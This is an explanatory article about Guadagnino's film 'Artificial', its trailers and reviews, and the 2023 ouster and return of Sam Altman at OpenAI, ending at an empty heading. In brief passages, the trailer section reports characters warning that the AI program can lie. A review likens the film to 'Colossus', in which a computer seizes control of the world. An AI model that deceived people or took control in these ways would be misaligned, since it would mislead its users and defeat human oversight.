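# The November 2026 trailer for Luca Guadagnino's film "Artificial"

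## Sam Altman's firing and return in November 2023

"Artificial" is a comedy drama by the Italian director Luca Guadagnino about five days in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Neon, the film's American distributor, released the full trailer on 18 November 2026, according to *'Artificial' Trailer* (Karlston, 2026). Andrew Garfield plays Altman, and Ike Barinholtz plays Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it. Yura Borisov, Monica Barbaro and Cooper Hoffman play the OpenAI leaders Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Greg Brockman. The film has played at festivals but is not yet on general release. Garfield denies Altman's claim that the two men waved at each other outside Altman's house during the shoot.

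### A company under a nonprofit's board

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can match people at most mental work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019, OpenAI's leaders added a commercial arm to raise capital for this expensive research. Investors in this arm could take profits up to a cap, while the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., kept control. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and computing credits and held a minority stake in the capped-profit company.

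By October 2023 investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, but their investment gave them no vote on who ran it. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission, and the independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted in the statement announcing Altman's departure. At an ordinary company of that size, the people with the most to lose from a sudden dismissal usually have some say in it, but Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of directors could also quickly remove any other director, without warning or a formal meeting, by agreeing in writing.

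The board had shrunk to six people after Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left. The three insiders were Altman; Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; and Sutskever, the chief scientist and another co-founder. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The three independent directors needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever gave them one.

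### The five days

OpenAI's directors fired Altman on a video call around noon, Pacific time, on Friday 17 November, while he was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix. They published a statement within the hour. It said, without giving an example, that a "deliberative review process" had led them to conclude that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job.

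The board named Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. She had led the development of ChatGPT and already ran research, product and safety. Brockman was to lose the chairmanship but keep his job. He quit the same afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*, and three senior researchers also resigned. Microsoft's executives had about a minute's notice of the announcement, and the company's shares fell by nearly 3 per cent.

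Investors began pressing for Altman's return almost at once. On Saturday the directors discussed it and agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass without a deal. Sutskever testified two years later, in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that the board also discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic, a rival laboratory, would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He remembered a call with Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei, and being "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

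On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, the board's appointee, wanted both men back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and dozens of employees announced that they were leaving. Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

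Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team, and it offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. On Monday, staff circulated a letter threatening to resign unless the board did, and 745 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because everyone who signed could get a job there.

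The figure is a poor measure of Altman's popularity, though. While he was out, a pending sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at $86 billion, was in danger. Toner later said that many employees also feared retaliation if they didn't support him. The most important signature was Sutskever's. By signing the letter and publicly apologising for his part in the firing, he left the three independent directors on their own.

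Altman and the board settled on the night of Tuesday 21 November, and by Wednesday he was chief executive again. Brockman returned with him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed on, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chairman and by the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman made concessions too, accepting an investigation into his conduct and returning without a board seat for himself or Brockman at that point.

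### The memo and the testimony

For months the public knew little about the board's reasons beyond its statement that Altman had not been consistently candid. A memo to staff ruled out malfeasance, and Shear denied that the board had acted over a particular disagreement about safety. Press reports that week suggested another cause, a warning from researchers to the board about a project called Q*, which was meant to improve AI's mathematical reasoning.

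Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024. She said that Altman had kept information from the board, including the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that two executives had told the directors about "psychological abuse" by Altman and given them screenshots to support their complaints.

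The most detailed evidence came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The suit concerned the company's turn towards profit, but a magistrate judge ruled that Altman's firing was relevant, so lawyers could question the people involved under oath. They deposed Sutskever on 1 October 2025.

He said he had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors after one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for it. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". When a lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

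Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He objected to the word "planning" because removing Altman had not been feasible for most of that time. He agreed that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which a series of departures created. He testified at the trial on 11 May 2026 that he had also spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He and Murati had talked about removing Altman "for a long time".

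Murati played a larger part than it seemed in 2023, when she appeared first as the board's choice and then as Altman's supporter. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from her, as did several of its accusations. Sutskever conceded under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer that he had not checked those accusations. For example, he wrote that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, citing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote, again on Murati's word, that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe. He said "it didn't occur to me" when asked why he had not checked this with Brockman.

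Sutskever's account of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that November, had the same weakness. In the memo, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether the model needed to go through an internal safety board. At the deposition, Sutskever could not say whether the model had gone through the board, or whether Altman had been for or against that. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only secondhand.

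Sutskever's testimony shows that the directors relied heavily on one executive's material, but it does not show that the accusations against Altman were false. Sutskever knew of no effort by the directors to interview the witnesses named in the memo. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. When the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but he said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Some of the memo rested on his own experience. He said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. If anything, those ties gave him a reason to go easy on Altman.

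Toner described the decision in similar terms in video testimony played at the trial. She said there was "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026), and that the directors had discussed among themselves "a pattern of behavior" that covered Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Her account and Sutskever's both explain the firing as a judgement about trust, and neither depends on Q*.

The deposition also helps explain why Sutskever changed sides. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. In a meeting after the firing, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that at that moment his own answer was "definitely"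 no.

### The outside review

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation that Altman had accepted, overseen by a committee of Taylor and Summers. The investigation ended in March 2024, and OpenAI published a summary but no full report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion and had fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board that month, and three new directors joined it.

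That finding did not clear Altman. A board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to, and the lawyers did not say that the directors had been wrong to distrust him. How the lawyers weighed the individual accusations is unknown. An investigation by The New Yorker in April 2026 found that WilmerHale's inquiry had produced no written report for release, though many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings instead, but a person involved disputed that.

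### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had no part in firing Altman. He was one of OpenAI's eleven co-founders and gave it $38 million in its early years, but he left its board in 2018 after failing to persuade the other leaders to accept his plans. He and the other founders had disagreed over money and control. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk's proposals for splitting the equity in a for-profit company had not reflected the other founders' work, and that he had wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya". By November 2023 Musk had his own AI company, xAI. He called the turmoil at OpenAI "troubling" and said that the board should explain itself.

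Elon Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed a new suit in federal court that August. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had helped to fund into a business. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's reorganisation and remove both men from their posts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft, which he accused of aiding the scheme, to give up as much as $180 billion in gains. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions and that the company had needed to restructure to compete.

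The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026 and lasted about three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, Fortune (2026) reported, and he had filed about four years after his last contribution. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026).

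The jurors therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's founding purpose. The verdict form covered only the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026). The jurors also weren't asked to decide whether the board had been right to fire Altman, since the testimony about November 2023 was evidence in a different dispute. Musk dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. As of early December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether the appeal had progressed.

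In a separate dispute, xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets. A San Francisco judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July.

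## What the September teaser and the November trailer show

Neon released the teaser on 8 September 2026, less than four months after the verdict in Musk's lawsuit and four weeks before the film was due to premiere at the New York Film Festival. The full trailer followed on 18 November. Garfield's Altman dominates both. In the teaser he looks forward to the upheaval AI will bring, but in the full trailer he barely listens when people warn him about it.

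### The teaser

Altman arrives at an isolated compound in a sleek car that the A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser* likened to the Batmobile. The radio station 105.7 KOKZ described the place as a cabin on the water. Excited voices talk over these shots, and one may be Barinholtz's Musk. Altman then walks down a staircase into a basement full of machine guns, according to The News International's *Andrew Garfield plays Sam Altman in first trailer for ‘Artificial’* (2026), and a monologue follows.

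PinkNews' *First look at Andrew Garfield as OpenAI billionaire Sam Altman in Artificial* (2026) has the longest published quotation from the speech. In it, he says "We opened Pandora's box together", calls the future inevitable, and predicts that countries will fall and industries collapse. He says that he and his listeners "get to be the ones to shepherd people into this new world" and that he is "so excited to see it". Out's *Andrew Garfield gives us the creeps in Luca Guadadgino's Artificial* also quotes him saying that they have created a machine that will solve the world's problems.

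Much of the menace comes from Altman's good mood. In the Greek myth, Pandora's box holds the world's evils, so he is happily admitting that he helped let something terrible out. The guns make the promise to shepherd people sound hollow, because they suggest he expects to need protection from those people.

Most reviewers found the teaser unsettling. Bonk (2026) headlined his article *The first trailer for the Sam Altman biopic is damn creepy*, and the A.V. Club's writer called the teaser "genuinely eerie". Esquire Singapore's *The Artificial Teaser Is Like The Social Network Meets Ex Machina* (2026) compares it to two films. *The Social Network* (2010) is David Fincher's drama about the founding of Facebook, in which Garfield played Mark Zuckerberg's discarded business partner. *Ex Machina* (2014) is a thriller about a technology boss who builds humanlike robots at a remote house.

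The gossip and film site LaineyGossip saw the film as more conventional, a prestige drama that Neon was positioning for awards. Its writer thought the teaser looked livelier than *The Social Reckoning*, the new Facebook film by Aaron Sorkin, who wrote *The Social Network*.

Little in these reactions suggests a comedy, although the screenwriter, Simon Rich, used to write for the sketch show *Saturday Night Live*. *Andrew Garfield's Sam Altman Wants to Change the World* (Knapp, 2026) called the film a "docudrama", and Esquire Singapore called it a biographical thriller.

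### The full trailer

The November trailer opens with a joke at Altman's expense. *Artificial Trailer Promises The Social Network for the AI Generation* (George, 2026), the fullest press account, describes Sutskever, played by Borisov, starting to explain how his program works. Altman stops sipping his drink and interrupts him with "Whoa, whoa, whoa." He takes off his sunglasses, smiles and says, "I'm not a scientist."

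A montage of lavish parties follows, which reminded George of *The Wolf of Wall Street*, Martin Scorsese's 2013 comedy about a crooked stockbroker. Between the parties, Altman shrugs off warnings from some people that he is promising more than the program can deliver, and from others that it can lie. A shaggy Jason Schwartzman plays one of the doomsayers, a character called Zeke, whose identity puzzled Kornits (2026), in *Trailer*.

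In the trailer's sharpest joke, Altman's team begs him to take safety more seriously, then the camera reveals that he is playing Candy Crush on his phone, as Strange (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman Can’t Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for ‘Artificial’*. The trailer also shows a bunker, presumably the armed basement from the teaser.

Musk appears in the November trailer, and Italiano (2026), in *Ike Barinholtz Debuts His Elon Musk In New Trailer For Horror-Comedy-Drama ‘Artificial’*, called it the first look at Barinholtz in the role. His part in the trailer seems small, since neither George nor Strange attributes a line or an action to him. That would fit Dark Horizons' early casting report, *Ike Barinholtz To Play Elon Musk*, which said Musk had only a handful of scenes.

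The synopsis published with the trailer covers a "two decade" arms race, a much longer period than the five days of the ouster. The race begins with a breakthrough involving Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher played by Mark Rylance. Altman, Musk and other Silicon Valley figures rush to take part, then fight over who should control the technology. The synopsis doesn't mention the firing, and George and Strange describe no scene of it in the trailer, but Flickering Myth's *Andrew Garfield is OpenAI’s Sam Altman in trailer for Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial* confirms that the story extends to Altman's removal and return.

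The additional scenes make Altman funnier and less imposing. In the teaser he has thought about the consequences of AI and welcomes them, while in the full trailer he is a host and salesman who leaves the science to Sutskever and the worrying to everyone else. The accusation against him is also more specific, because the audience now sees him ignore particular problems that colleagues raise. But he has also built a bunker, which suggests that he takes the danger seriously, at least where his own safety is concerned.

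### Whether the trailers make Altman a villain

The Dark Horizons casting report described Musk, not Altman, as a corporate "villain" who would also be "comic relief". Reviewers of the full trailer were harsh about Altman in other terms. Strange called the film "clearly an unflattering portrayal", focused on Altman's alleged disregard for safety and his "loose relationship with the truth". George saw both Altman and the Zuckerberg of *The Social Network* as men whose faith in their own brilliance becomes reckless, at everyone else's expense, but he found Garfield's Altman "far more fun".

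The kindest description comes from the headline of the A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield makes Sam Altman almost charming in full Artificial trailer*, but the article itself is less kind. Its writer wonders whether people who met Altman before OpenAI might have fallen for his grin and nonchalance, then decides that the charm is probably Garfield's. The writer says the nonchalance soon turns out to be "a frightening breach of public trust".

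The reviewers disagree about how likeable this Altman is, but hardly at all about how he behaves. His charm is a weak defence, because a salesman who overpromises needs charm to succeed. Whether he is a villain depends on whether the word requires bad intent. The teaser comes closer to showing bad intent, because he is thrilled at the prospect of countries falling. Playing Candy Crush through a safety meeting shows negligence rather than bad intent.

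Neither trailer is enough to tell how favorably the film portrays Altman. Inverse wrote in September that it is hard to judge a movie by its trailer, and Neon's two trailers illustrate this, since the gloating prophet and the distracted party host come from the same film. An editor can also lay a line of dialogue over a shot from another scene, or cut away before a character answers an accusation. Trailers are better evidence of performance. Strange, for instance, thought the earlier footage showed how well Garfield had caught Altman's movements and way of speaking. Judging the character requires knowing what his choices lead to and whether the people warning him turn out to be right. The festival reviews are a better guide to that because the critics who wrote them saw the whole film.

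### Release dates

Neon plans a limited release in the United States on 25 December 2026 and a wide release on 8 January 2027. The company announced the Christmas opening and a January expansion along with the teaser. The title of the November video, preserved in the file name of a still on Flickering Myth's page, gives the exact January date: "In Select Theaters Christmas Day Everywhere January 8". Karlston and Strange report the same two dates.

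The A.V. Club's article on the full trailer gives 10 January for the wide release. That is almost certainly a mistake, because 10 January is a Sunday and American distributors normally open films on Fridays. A British listing gives 22 January 2027, which may be the UK release date, but Neon's announcement doesn't confirm it.

The Christmas opening is an awards-qualifying run, according to Dark Horizons' *First Trailer*. Films generally have to open in American cinemas before the end of the year to compete at the following spring's Oscars. Opening in a few cinemas in December lets Neon enter "Artificial" for this season's awards and hold the wide release until after the holidays.

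## How the finished film portrays Altman and Musk

The 140-minute "Artificial" had its world premiere at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026 and played at the London Film Festival later that month. It portrays Altman as charming, funny and untrustworthy, and Musk mostly as a figure of fun, but neither is the main character. Guadagnino and Rich tell most of the story from the point of view of Ilya Sutskever, the scientist whose vote allowed the board to fire Altman.

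### Sutskever's story

The film begins in Toronto in 2003, when Sutskever, a 17-year-old student, walks in on Geoffrey Hinton and asks to work with him. *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times* (Yorke, 2026) reports that Hinton turns him away, but Sutskever immediately returns and shows him on the board what his research has missed. In *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI*, Adams (2026) describes Sutskever erasing Hinton's calculations after barely greeting him. Rylance's Hinton, who quotes poetry at every opportunity, seems used to such behavior.

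The story then moves forward chronologically, with intertitles marking the years. Adams found that Sutskever's receding hair marked them just as well. In 2012 Hinton and Sutskever auction their working AI model, and both men end up at Google. Mann (2026), in *Artificial*, a review from the London festival, also sets the opening scene in 2012. He has probably confused it with the auction, since Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, agrees with Yorke that the scene takes place in 2003.

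Sutskever is unhappy at Google, where Chris O'Dowd plays an executive who can't see how the company would make money from AI. Mann singles out a November 2014 meeting, chaired by O'Dowd's character, at which Sutskever suggests that artificial general intelligence might be 30 or 40 years away. Hinton calls this "dangerous nonsense" and says it will take at least a century. The scene is funny in hindsight, and it also prepares for Altman's entrance. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) points out that nobody around Sutskever shares his idea of how fast the work should go, which leaves him vulnerable to someone who does.

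By the end of 2015 he has left to found OpenAI with Altman, Musk and several others. The company starts out in Greg Brockman's apartment. Dario Amodei, who will later found Anthropic, arrives from Google within months, and Mira Murati joins as the company grows. She and Hinton become the film's voices of caution. The climax, late in the film, is the showdown between Altman, Sutskever and the board during Altman's five-day ouster in November 2023. Altman wins with what Cheshire calls a "fast and successful campaign" to overthrow his opponents.

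Critics disagreed about the long build-up to them. Mann loved the first half, which he found surprisingly light for Guadagnino, and liked the second half less. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, thought the first half had too much to explain and took too long over it, but she admired the tension that came later.

Reports that Sutskever was the hero began well before the premiere. In *Explosive OpenAI film features ‘unsympathetic’ portrayal of Sam Altman*, published in May 2026, Siegel (2026) wrote that Borisov's character, Sutskever, was the "star and hero". Her information came from people who knew the project, not from test-screening audiences. One of them had read the shooting script and thought Sutskever "got most screwed". A month later the film site World of Reel described Sutskever as idealistic and slightly naïve, and Altman as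 a man who "connives his way to the top".

The festival reviews support most of this. Yorke says the film is told mainly from Sutskever's perspective. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* calls him the heart of the film and describes him as so earnest that he can't lie, even when the company's future depends on it.

Sutskever is a compromised hero. In the first part of the film he is in a hurry, while Hinton wants to know that the technology is safe before going further. He then gives Altman the expertise to build a technology that he himself comes to fear. Yorke compares their partnership to a pact with the Devil, and Adams says Sutskever is the last person to notice what kind of people he has joined. When he stands up to Altman, he puts the company at risk and loses. Guadagnino and Rich treat him as the most sympathetic of the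 founders but still hold him responsible for what the founders did.

### Altman's charm and what lies behind it

Altman first appears wooing Sutskever, who feels unappreciated at Google. An enthusiastic hiker and talker, Altman gives him the admiration he has been missing. Cheshire says that Altman recognises the younger man's genius and offers him a venture that will benefit humanity immensely and make its founders rich. The A.V. Club's critic notes that when Altman embraces Sutskever, Guadagnino moves the camera in on Garfield's hand. The gesture is affectionate but also looks possessive.

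Altman later does something similar to a whole company. Around campfires and at keg parties, he leads the staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" (artificial general intelligence). Sutskever is too absorbed in his laptop to notice what is happening. Adams thinks Altman is gradually turning the staff into "a cult of exactly one", with himself as the object of worship. The parties and the bunker from the trailers are part of this portrayal. Adams compares it all to a 2000s teen comedy in which the overgrown boys are in charge of a dangerous technology.

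In the boardroom scenes, Altman uses his charm against his opponents. Cheshire says his personal power matters more as the story goes on, most of all in the final confrontation with Sutskever and the directors. Gohil was struck by how confident he remains while the company around him is in doubt. These scenes help explain how Altman gets his way after the directors, who have the legal power, dismiss him, an outcome that could otherwise look odd on screen.

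Guadagnino and Rich have two main criticisms of Altman. One is that he chooses speed over safety. OpenAI starts with ethical ideals, Altman pushes it to grow at the expense of those ideals, and events give sceptics such as Hinton good reason for their doubts. Rich told the audience after the New York premiere that he has worried about AI since a childhood friend warned him about it.

The other, more personal charge is dishonesty. *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (mxdwn Movies, 2026) quotes The Hollywood Reporter, which called Garfield's Altman "a completely dishonest personality" who tells people how much he likes them and then betrays them behind their backs. The main example is his friendship with Sutskever, and Yorke calls Altman a fake best friend.

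Yet Yorke also writes that Altman is the only consistent one among the film's many "grifters", because he "never feigns benevolence". That is hard to reconcile with Altman being completely dishonest, or with his promises to Sutskever. Perhaps he lies to people about his loyalty to them but makes little effort to hide his ambition. On that reading, Sutskever could have seen Altman's ambition but preferred the flattery.

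Critics differ on how far this makes Altman a villain, a question the trailers left open. The headline of the A.V. Club's review compares him to a Bond villain. Cheshire calls him "a gifted leader and a quasi-sociopath", but doesn't think the film is an indictment of the people building AI. Gohil found Altman harder to understand the longer she watched.

*In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed* (Ryan, 2026) contrasts the film with *The Social Network*. Ryan argues that Fincher came close to revering his Zuckerberg, who was not a good man but was recognisably human, driven by the feeling that others looked down on him. Garfield's Altman reminded Ryan more of *The Wolf of Wall Street*, except that this "dirtbag party boy" is in charge of humanity's future.

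Californian sunlight repeatedly pours into the frame and makes the characters, especially Altman, squint or cover their eyes. The A.V. Club's critic takes this as an attempt by Guadagnino and his cinematographer, Malik Hassan Sayeed, to throw light on backroom deals.

### Musk as a joke with money

Barinholtz's Musk first appears as Altman's friend and helps recruit Sutskever, although he is sceptical about the new venture. Yorke describes him as Altman's "insatiable patron". His impatience is a running joke, and Mann quotes him barking, "I'm not good at waiting." At the London screening Mann attended, the audience laughed every time Musk came into a room.

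Musk's part seems fairly small, as the early casting report suggested. Critics mostly connect him with the founding of OpenAI, and none of them gives his screen time. He had left OpenAI long before Altman's firing, so a film that tells events in order has little reason to include him in the climax.

Critics agree that Barinholtz plays Musk broadly, but they disagree about whether the performance works. Mann thought he had caught Musk perfectly. Gohil called him "an absolute delight" and found some of the funniest moments in the clashes between the film's outsized personalities. Cheshire was less sure. He placed the acting along a semicircle, with Borisov's realism at one end, Barinholtz's "cartoonish" Musk at the other and Garfield borrowing from both. He said Musk is so broad that the performance "almost doesn't work". ScreenAnarchy's critic didn't think it worked at all. She found the parody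 jarring and thought Rich had fallen back on the sketch comedy he used to write.

The role also has some menace. Adams counts Musk and Altman among the "sharks" who are drawn to Sutskever's idealism and want to exploit his vision of a better world for their own benefit. Yorke places Musk and Altman on one side of the story and Sutskever and Hinton on the other. Musk's manner is comic, but his money makes him a threat. The comedy probably weakens that threat, since it gives the audience less reason to fear him. Altman gets laughs too, but Garfield makes it believable that clever people would trust him, which is more worrying than anything critics report about Musk.

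### What critics concluded

The film's early score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes was very high. Stern (2026), in *'Artificial' Reviews Are In*, reported 92 per cent from 13 reviews on 7 October. A day later, Rotten Tomatoes' *Artificial (2026)* showed 95 per cent from 19 reviews. Each figure reflects a single negative review. The score measures the share of critics who liked a film at all, so mild approval counts as much as a rave, and the October figures predate several later reviews.

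Cheshire, who writes for RogerEbert.com, was among the most enthusiastic reviewers. He called "Artificial" filmmaking "of a very high order" and arguably Guadagnino's best work. He praised its atmosphere and momentum, and said newcomers to the subject could follow it as easily as people who had read the news. He also thought the film was timely. A month earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, had warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Cheshire suggested that the debate that followed might make this the most important dramatic film of the year.

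Zacharek's TIME review, *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future* (2026), called the film "despairing, but also exhilarating". Stern's round-up also includes praise from Variety's Clayton Davis, who called it Guadagnino's "best film in a decade". Joshua Rothkopf of the Los Angeles Times called it the "spiritual sequel" to *The Social Network* and found its vision as frightening as that of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 thriller about a military computer that takes control of the world. The A.V. Club was more measured and gave it a B, though its critic liked the sharp editing and the odd-couple pairing of Altman and Sutskever.

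Screen International called the film "surprisingly toothless" and complained that the screenplay gave no "real insight" into the people who make the technology. Consequence gave it a B, but thought that other true stories about Silicon Valley were at least as good and that this one was "not steeped in subtlety". At Slant, Eli Friedberg gave it two and a half stars out of four, though he saw something incisive in the "queasily erotic" relationship between Altman and Sutskever.

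ScreenAnarchy's critic made the fullest case against the film. She wrote that Rich and Guadagnino argue AI is dangerous because of the moral failings of the people who build it, yet include very few real human exchanges. She thought Borisov had nothing to play but his character's intense focus, first on the beauty of his creation and later on the disaster it may cause, and that the second half reduced him to "personified idealism". She also thought the writers had made clever people stupid so that nobody could miss the message, and that the direction overwhelmed the story. But she praised Garfield for turning a thinly written Altman into a convincing man whose affection you can't help wanting.

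Cheshire called Borisov's performance the most focused and realistic in the film, and Ryan thought the film did "a great job" of explaining who these people are and what drives them. Borisov's detractor and his admirers describe his Sutskever in much the same way, as single-minded and sincere, so much of the dispute is about how the characters are written, Sutskever above all. If those qualities are enough for a protagonist, the film has a tragedy at its centre, but if not, Altman is the only fully drawn person in a story that is supposed to be about Sutskever.

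ScreenAnarchy's critic also predicted that the film would win nearly universal praise simply because almost everyone now fears its subject. This is partly right. Cheshire praises the film most highly for its importance, and Matt Neglia of Next Best Picture said that it "might be the most urgently relevant film of our time". But topicality can't explain the praise for Garfield, which comes from both the film's admirers and its detractors.

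### Garfield on playing Altman

Garfield traces his interest in the role to *The Social Network*, in which he nearly played Zuckerberg before Fincher cast him as Eduardo Saverin. Del Fabbro reports in *Andrew Garfield ‘fascinated’ by psychology of OpenAI tech giant Sam Altman* that he told Esquire UK he had been fascinated by the psychology of such men since missing that chance, and now felt closer to understanding it. Garfield imagines that to Altman "everything's a game", and that Altman believes he is the most "good" person playing and has to win because otherwise Musk will. This gives Musk a larger place in Altman's mind than he has in the plot. It also makes Altman sincere in a way few reviewers noticed, since a man who believes this can excuse almost anything he does.

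In the same interview, Garfield said that it takes "a certain ability to disassociate" to put yourself in charge of a technology when you know how badly it will harm humanity's soul. He presented this as an interpretation, saying that he had never met Altman and had worked from the script, court transcripts, interviews and his own research. He didn't enjoy the job much, because finding something in common with a character like Altman meant drawing on parts of himself that he dislikes, and he was glad when it was over.

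Garfield also said on the podcast SmartLess that he was "really scared" of a backlash because he was playing one of the most powerful people on the planet, according to PinkNews' *Andrew Garfield ‘really scared’ of backlash to playing Sam Altman*. He joked that Altman had probably hacked his phone. He hoped the film was not "villainising anyone" and said Guadagnino's work explores the grey areas of being human. Among critics, Gohil found that ambiguity in the film, but others talked about sociopaths and Bond villains.

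In September Garfield told the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel that he had stopped using ChatGPT after making the film, just as he had left Facebook after *The Social Network*. ThePrint's *Andrew Garfield quits ChatGPT after playing OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026) notes that he gave no exact reason, saying only that the more you know, the more you realise that we are heading into "very unknown territory". He added that nobody knows who will lose their job or how the economy will work for ordinary people, but promised it would be "awesome", which sounds like a parody of a technology executive.

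By November Garfield was more relaxed about how the role might affect his reputation. Jesse Eisenberg, who played Zuckerberg in 2010, has said he doesn't want to keep being associated with the part, and he chose not to return for *The Social Reckoning*. When GQ asked Garfield whether he had the same worry about Altman, he said, "I'm not concerned about that," and added that Eisenberg shouldn't be either. The A.V. Club's *Unlike Jesse Eisenberg, Andrew Garfield isn't worried about being associated* reports that he expects to make other films. He also thinks an older role will outlast this one, and said his obituary will begin with the words "Erstwhile Spider-Man".

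## How far the film follows the record

At the London Film Festival on 11 October, Garfield said of his character, "It's not him." He called the film "an idea of what this story is", according to Reuters' *Andrew Garfield says OpenAI film ‘Artificial’ turns lens on creators* (2026). That description fits, because the main events in "Artificial" happened, and many of the people involved have described them in interviews or under oath, but Rich and Guadagnino changed some of the details, mostly who did what and why. For instance, they give Altman a chant that Sutskever led, and they put more weight on AI safety than OpenAI's directors did when explaining the ouster.

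### What the script rests on

Neither Rich nor Guadagnino appears to have said publicly which sources the screenplay draws on. After the New York premiere, Rich spoke about his fear of AI, not his research. Garfield has said more about his preparation, but Del Fabbro's report doesn't identify the court transcripts he used.

Guadagnino shot the film in 2025. Musk's lawsuit had produced filings and hearings by then, but the trial, with its testimony from Altman, Sutskever and Toner, was still months away. Lawyers did not question Sutskever about his memo until 1 October 2025, which was probably too late to shape the script. Guadagnino could still change the emphasis in editing, but the actors had less of the record to work from than the public has now.

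Monica Barbaro, who plays Murati, told Reuters that this was a problem during the shoot. The cast would be on set watching two of the people they were portraying argue on Twitter. She said she wanted to be truthful, "but the truth seems to change every month".

It is unconfirmed whether the film carries a disclaimer, or whether anyone portrayed in it sold the rights to their story or advised the production. Altman had no contact with the actor playing him. Filmmakers in the United States don't generally need a public figure's permission. In 2018 a California appeals court threw out a suit by the actress Olivia de Havilland over a television drama that portrayed her without her consent. A public figure who sues for defamation must also prove that the makers knew a damaging claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

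### Sutskever, Hinton and Google

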